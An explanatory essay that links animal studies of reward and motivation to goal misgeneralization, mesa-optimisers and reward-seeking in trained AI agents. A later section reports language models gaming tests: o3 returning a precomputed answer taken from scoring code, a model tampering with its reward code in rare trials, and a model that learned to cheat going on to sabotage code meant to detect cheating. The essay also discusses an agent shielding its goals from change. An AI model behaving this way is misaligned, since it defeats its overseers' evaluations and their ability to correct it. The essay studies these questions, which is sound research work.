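When people say that a rat running down path 3 is seeking reward, they can mean three things. They may mean that the rat is after the food, which its brain represents as the goal, or that it is after the signal that food triggers in its brain. They may also mean that rats behave this way because evolution favoured those that got enough to eat. Hungry rats will also work for saccharin, which tastes sweet and triggers the signal but contains no energy to keep them alive.

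The same distinction applies to a program. Its designers have a goal for it, they write a rule that scores its behaviour, and the trained network may steer towards some outcome of its own. If the goal, the rule and the outcome differ, the network could plan very well and still pursue something nobody wanted.

### Learning what a food is worth

*On the origin of the reward function* describes the common assumption that evolution has made some outcomes, such as food, innately good for an animal and others, such as pain, innately bad. How good a food is also depends on how hungry the animal is, and rats must learn this partly from experience.

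Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and disconnected the lever and chain. The rats pressed no more than they pulled, even though sugar water should now have been the better reward. Rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty before they first saw the lever pressed much more than they pulled. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. An animal has to consume a reward in a particular state of need before its goal-directed actions reflect how good the reward is in that state.

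The same happens with hunger. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 study in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. When he later made some of them hungry, they pressed no more than the others unless they had already tried the food while hungry. Similarly, according to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, rats that learn to press while hungry keep pressing when full until they have eaten the food while full. This is compatible with the devaluation tests in which rats ate their fill of one food beforehand, because they could learn from that meal that they no longer wanted the food.

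The requirement has limits. Rats adjust at once if the sugar water is very dilute, perhaps because it tastes like the plain water they have often drunk when thirsty. In the 1990s, Robert Rescorla also reported results that cast doubt on whether rats always need to taste a food again after illness has devalued it.

Incentive learning suggests that an animal's planning system values an outcome partly by remembering how good it was, and this memory can be out of date. A rat could therefore find an excellent route to a food it has no use for, or ignore a route to one it badly needs.

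### Rats that suddenly want salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found a case where rats did not need to taste anything again. They fitted each of 12 rats with a tube into its mouth. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall, the tube squirted in water about three times as salty as the sea. The lever was only a cue, and the rats did not have to press it. They soon learned to turn away from it, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing.

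After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that create a strong need for salt, a state the rats had probably never been in before. The next day, the salt lever came out without any salt water, and the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it the first time it appeared. They showed no new interest in the lever that had been paired with nothing, so the drugs had not made all levers attractive. Once the rats' salt levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its appeal.

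An agent that stores a single learned value for each cue could not do this. The lever's value would still be negative on that first appearance, and would rise only after the rat had tasted the salt and liked it. Robinson and Berridge use a model that adds a term for the state of the body, which in simplified form is:

motivation = learned value + log κ

In the normal state κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so motivation equals the learned value. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −1. If the need for salt raises κ to 10, motivation becomes −1 + 2.3 = 1.3, and the rat approaches. If κ applied to every cue, the same increase would also make the third lever attractive, so it has to apply only to cues for salt. The model therefore works only if the rat remembers what the lever predicts, as well as how unpleasant it was.

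The successor representation is another way to think about this, because it keeps predictions separate from rewards. If the lever predicts a salty taste, and an innate circuit raises the value of that taste when the body needs salt, the lever becomes attractive immediately. The thirsty rats at the sugar-water lever had a similar prediction, but apparently had no such circuit to update the value that guided their pressing.

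In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes suggests that timing explains most of the difference. The salt arrived as the lever withdrew, whereas a rat that presses for sugar water has to walk to a tray and open a flap. He proposes that the brain predicts bodily events such as a salty taste only a few seconds ahead, and that innate circuits can respond only to those predictions. A more general prediction of value covers earlier actions in a sequence, but it has to be learned. Balleine's results fit this idea. Rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but did not then open the flap, the step just before the food.

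A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague fits it too. One group of rats got salt water by pressing a lever, and plain water came at other times whatever they did. A second group pressed for plain water, and the salt water came whatever they did. When the rats later needed salt, both groups pressed the lever about equally often, though it no longer delivered anything, and they pressed more if they had been given salt water more often in training. The need for salt seems to have excited them in a place where they had found it, without directing them to the action that had earned it.

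Byrnes acknowledges other explanations for the original result. The rats could have been slightly short of salt at times earlier in their lives, and learned then that salty food was good. Salt may also be a special case, since a severe lack of it can kill. But if he is right about timing, a rat that newly needs salt should approach a cue in front of it more readily than it works out a long route to a salt supply. Earlier studies that Robinson and Berridge cite complicate this prediction, because rats that needed salt also returned at once to places where they had tasted it.

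### Pressing for the signal itself

A rat can normally trigger its reward signal only through something like food. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, gave rats a more direct way by implanting electrodes in their brains that delivered a brief pulse of current each time the rat pressed a lever. When the electrode was in certain places, rats pressed hundreds of times an hour, although the pulses met no bodily need. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy let rats press for either food or stimulation for only an hour a day. Some spent so much of that hour on stimulation that they starved.

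This is the clearest evidence that an animal can pursue something very close to the reward signal, even when doing so threatens its survival. It is less clear what the rat represents as its goal. The rat may want the sensation that the current causes, or the current may make the lever attractive, much as a need for salt did in Robinson and Berridge's experiment. Neither explanation requires the rat to have any notion of a reward signal. The self-stimulation experiment also depended on a lever that no rat would find in the wild.

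Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertising, described the opposite problem in 1961: animals that stopped doing what earned them food. They had taught a raccoon to drop coins into a box, but once it had to deliver two coins, it spent its time rubbing them together and dipping them in and out of the box. Pigs that had learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank began to drop them on the way, toss them in the air and push them along the ground with their snouts. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and was not earning enough food for the day.

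A learner that only repeated rewarded actions, or only maximised reward, should have dropped these habits because they delayed the food. The Brelands pointed out that raccoons rub and wash their food and pigs root for theirs. The animals had learned from rewards that the coins led to food, and instinct influenced what they did next. They treated the coins like food, much as the rats in the salt experiment nibbled a metal lever.

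### Goals that earn the same reward

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues consider how such gaps could arise in a trained network. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimiser because it searches for connection strengths that earn a lot of reward. If the resulting network also searches in this way, it is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective (the mesa-objective) may differ from the one used in training.

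Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes where every door is red, and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things will both earn 1 in every maze, so the reward cannot favour one over the other. They will behave differently only in a maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door. There, the second agent may still plan its route perfectly, but it will head for the red object instead of the door.

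Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced brains with other goals, so some people decide not to have children. They present the comparison as an illustration and warn that it would not survive close scrutiny. Still, the example shows that selection can produce a capable planner without giving it the objective it was selected for.

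In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed similar failures in networks trained by model-free reinforcement learning. In their best-known experiment, they trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the far right of the level. When they later moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

| Rewarded outcome | What was different in training | What agents tended to do in the test |
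|---|---|---|
| Reaching a coin | The coin was always at the far end | Ran to the far end without the coin |
| Reaching cheese in a maze | The cheese was always in the top right corner | Went to the top right corner |
| Opening chests with keys | Keys were scarcer than chests | Collected more keys than they could use |

The keys resemble the Brelands' coins, because in both cases something that used to lead to reward stayed attractive when pursuing it no longer helped. Langosco and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When they placed the coin randomly in even a few per cent of the training levels, agents ignored it much less often.

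These agents kept their skills and lost the intended goal, but the coin experiment does not show that they were planning towards another one, because a simple rule such as "keep right and avoid obstacles" would produce the same behaviour. To show that an agent has a goal, researchers need to find something inside it that represents the goal and changes where the agent goes. In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alex Turner and colleagues partly did this with a network trained to find cheese in mazes. They found 11 channels that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the network by changing the channels' activity. The network sometimes went to the top right corner instead of the cheese, so it seemed to have more than one goal, depending on the maze.

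The Sokoban network is better evidence of a planner whose preferences differ from its reward. Training had penalised every step, but in tests the network could still prefer a longer path.

### Language models that cheat on tests

Language models can now score well in ways their designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported several examples in June 2025. In one, it had asked o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to make a program run faster. The model instead wrote code that found the correct answer, already computed, inside the scoring software and returned it. When METR asked o3 whether the user would want this kind of behaviour, it answered no every time.

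When METR tested o3, the model pursued a passing score, which had presumably gone together with reward during training. The test itself offered no reward, because METR was not training the model. A rat that presses a disconnected lever is in a similar position. The model's answers also suggest that it could recognise the designers' intention without acting on it.

A model that cared about the reward signal itself might try to change how its reward is calculated. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested this by training a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then giving it access to code that appeared to set its reward. The model altered the code in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is some evidence that learning to cheat on tasks does not readily produce a desire for reward, although the model may have left the code alone for other reasons,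 such as its earlier training to be honest.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that rewarding the same act can have different effects on a model. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where these tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other settings, such as by sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The same tricks were rewarded in both cases, so the difference must have come from the instructions. Designers therefore cannot tell from the rewarded behaviour alone what a model will learn to pursue.

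### Does reward become the goal?

Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes an agent but does not generally become its goal. By his definition, an agent optimises reward only if it would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task unrewarded. For example, a person who optimised reward would rather have the brain signal that pizza triggers than eat the pizza.

Turner's argument starts from what reward does during training. The actor-critic rule that trained the Sokoban network uses reward to strengthen or weaken the network's actions, but the network need not consult its predicted return to choose them. If the network was responding to boxes and targets when it earned a reward, training strengthens those responses. Turner therefore expects an agent trained to put away rubbish to care about rubbish, and to have little reason to seize the button that delivers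 its reward.

Turner's argument is much weaker for an agent with built-in planning. The tree-search agent in the three-path maze does aim for predicted reward, because its designers wrote a rule that picks the action with the highest predicted total. Turner limited his argument mainly to model-free methods that adjust a policy directly.

He also argued that selecting agents for high reward does not imply that they will want reward, since this selects equally for wanting anything that always accompanies it. The red doors are an example. Outside such examples, however, task and reward rarely match perfectly. If agents could earn reward without doing the task in one episode out of a hundred, one that aimed for reward would earn slightly more over time, and training could gradually favour it. The coin experiment gives this objection some support, because a few unusual levels were enough to change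 what agents pursued. But those levels taught them to pursue the coin, which is still an outcome in the game and not the reward signal.

Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, describes a "steered optimiser" as an agent with a built-in planner and a separate steering part that sends it rewards. He thinks the brain works this way. The planner tries to work out what the rewards have in common and adopts that as a goal. For example, when a person tries a new food and finds it delicious, the steering part has given the planner a new goal, and the person may make elaborate plans to get that food again. In Hubinger and colleagues' scenario, it would take a great many rounds of training to produce the planner, whereas a steered optimiser has one from the start and could acquire a new goal from a single taste.

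Incentive learning fits this picture closely, since one drink while thirsty can change what a rat works for. The salt experiment shows that innate circuits can also sometimes change an animal's motivation without another taste. Neither result shows that the planner itself is innate, because a planner learned earlier in life could receive new goals in the same way.

In Byrnes's account, a planner can also avoid having its goals changed by reward. Someone may refuse to try a drug because they expect that addiction would stop them caring about the things they care about now. An agent that anticipates such changes might never explore the situations in which reward conflicts with its present goals, and so might keep those goals. Rats in a self-stimulation experiment can't anticipate the change, because they discover what the lever does by pressing it, and by then the current has already begun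 to change what they want.

Turner and others also point to people as evidence, since most people care more about friends or work than about the activity of their dopamine cells. Critics object that brains contain much besides a policy trained on reward. Evolution could have built in a fear of death or a desire to care for children. If it did, people's goals are weak evidence of what reward alone would produce in a network. The Brelands' pigs and the salt-deprived rats support this objection, because innate responses changed their behaviour in ways that their past rewards do not explain. A defender of the comparison can reply that some artificial agents also have parts that reward does not train, such as a world model that learns from prediction errors. This makes it more reasonable to compare people with those agents, but not with a network trained on reward alone.

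In 2025, Turner accepted that language models weaken one of his original arguments. He had assumed that an agent would have no thoughts about reward early in training, so training would have none to strengthen. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now thinks it more likely that training could produce a model that wants reward, though he still does not expect this without some deliberate push. A model that writes about getting a high reward in its reasoning may not want reward for its own sake. It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it learned from text about AI systems, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

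Self-stimulation and the coin experiment show that an animal can learn to pursue something very like the reward signal, and that a network can earn reward for years of simulated play while learning to pursue something else. Neither outcome is guaranteed, so researchers have to test each agent, ideally by making it choose between completing a task and increasing its reward.

*two notions of a goal* points out that an agent whose training has ended can only act on the goals it already has, while people and other animals keep acquiring goals as they act. A rat that takes a long detour to a food can discover, when it eats, that it no longer likes the food. The coin agent's connections are fixed after training, so missing the coin in one level does not make it more likely to stop for the coin in the next.
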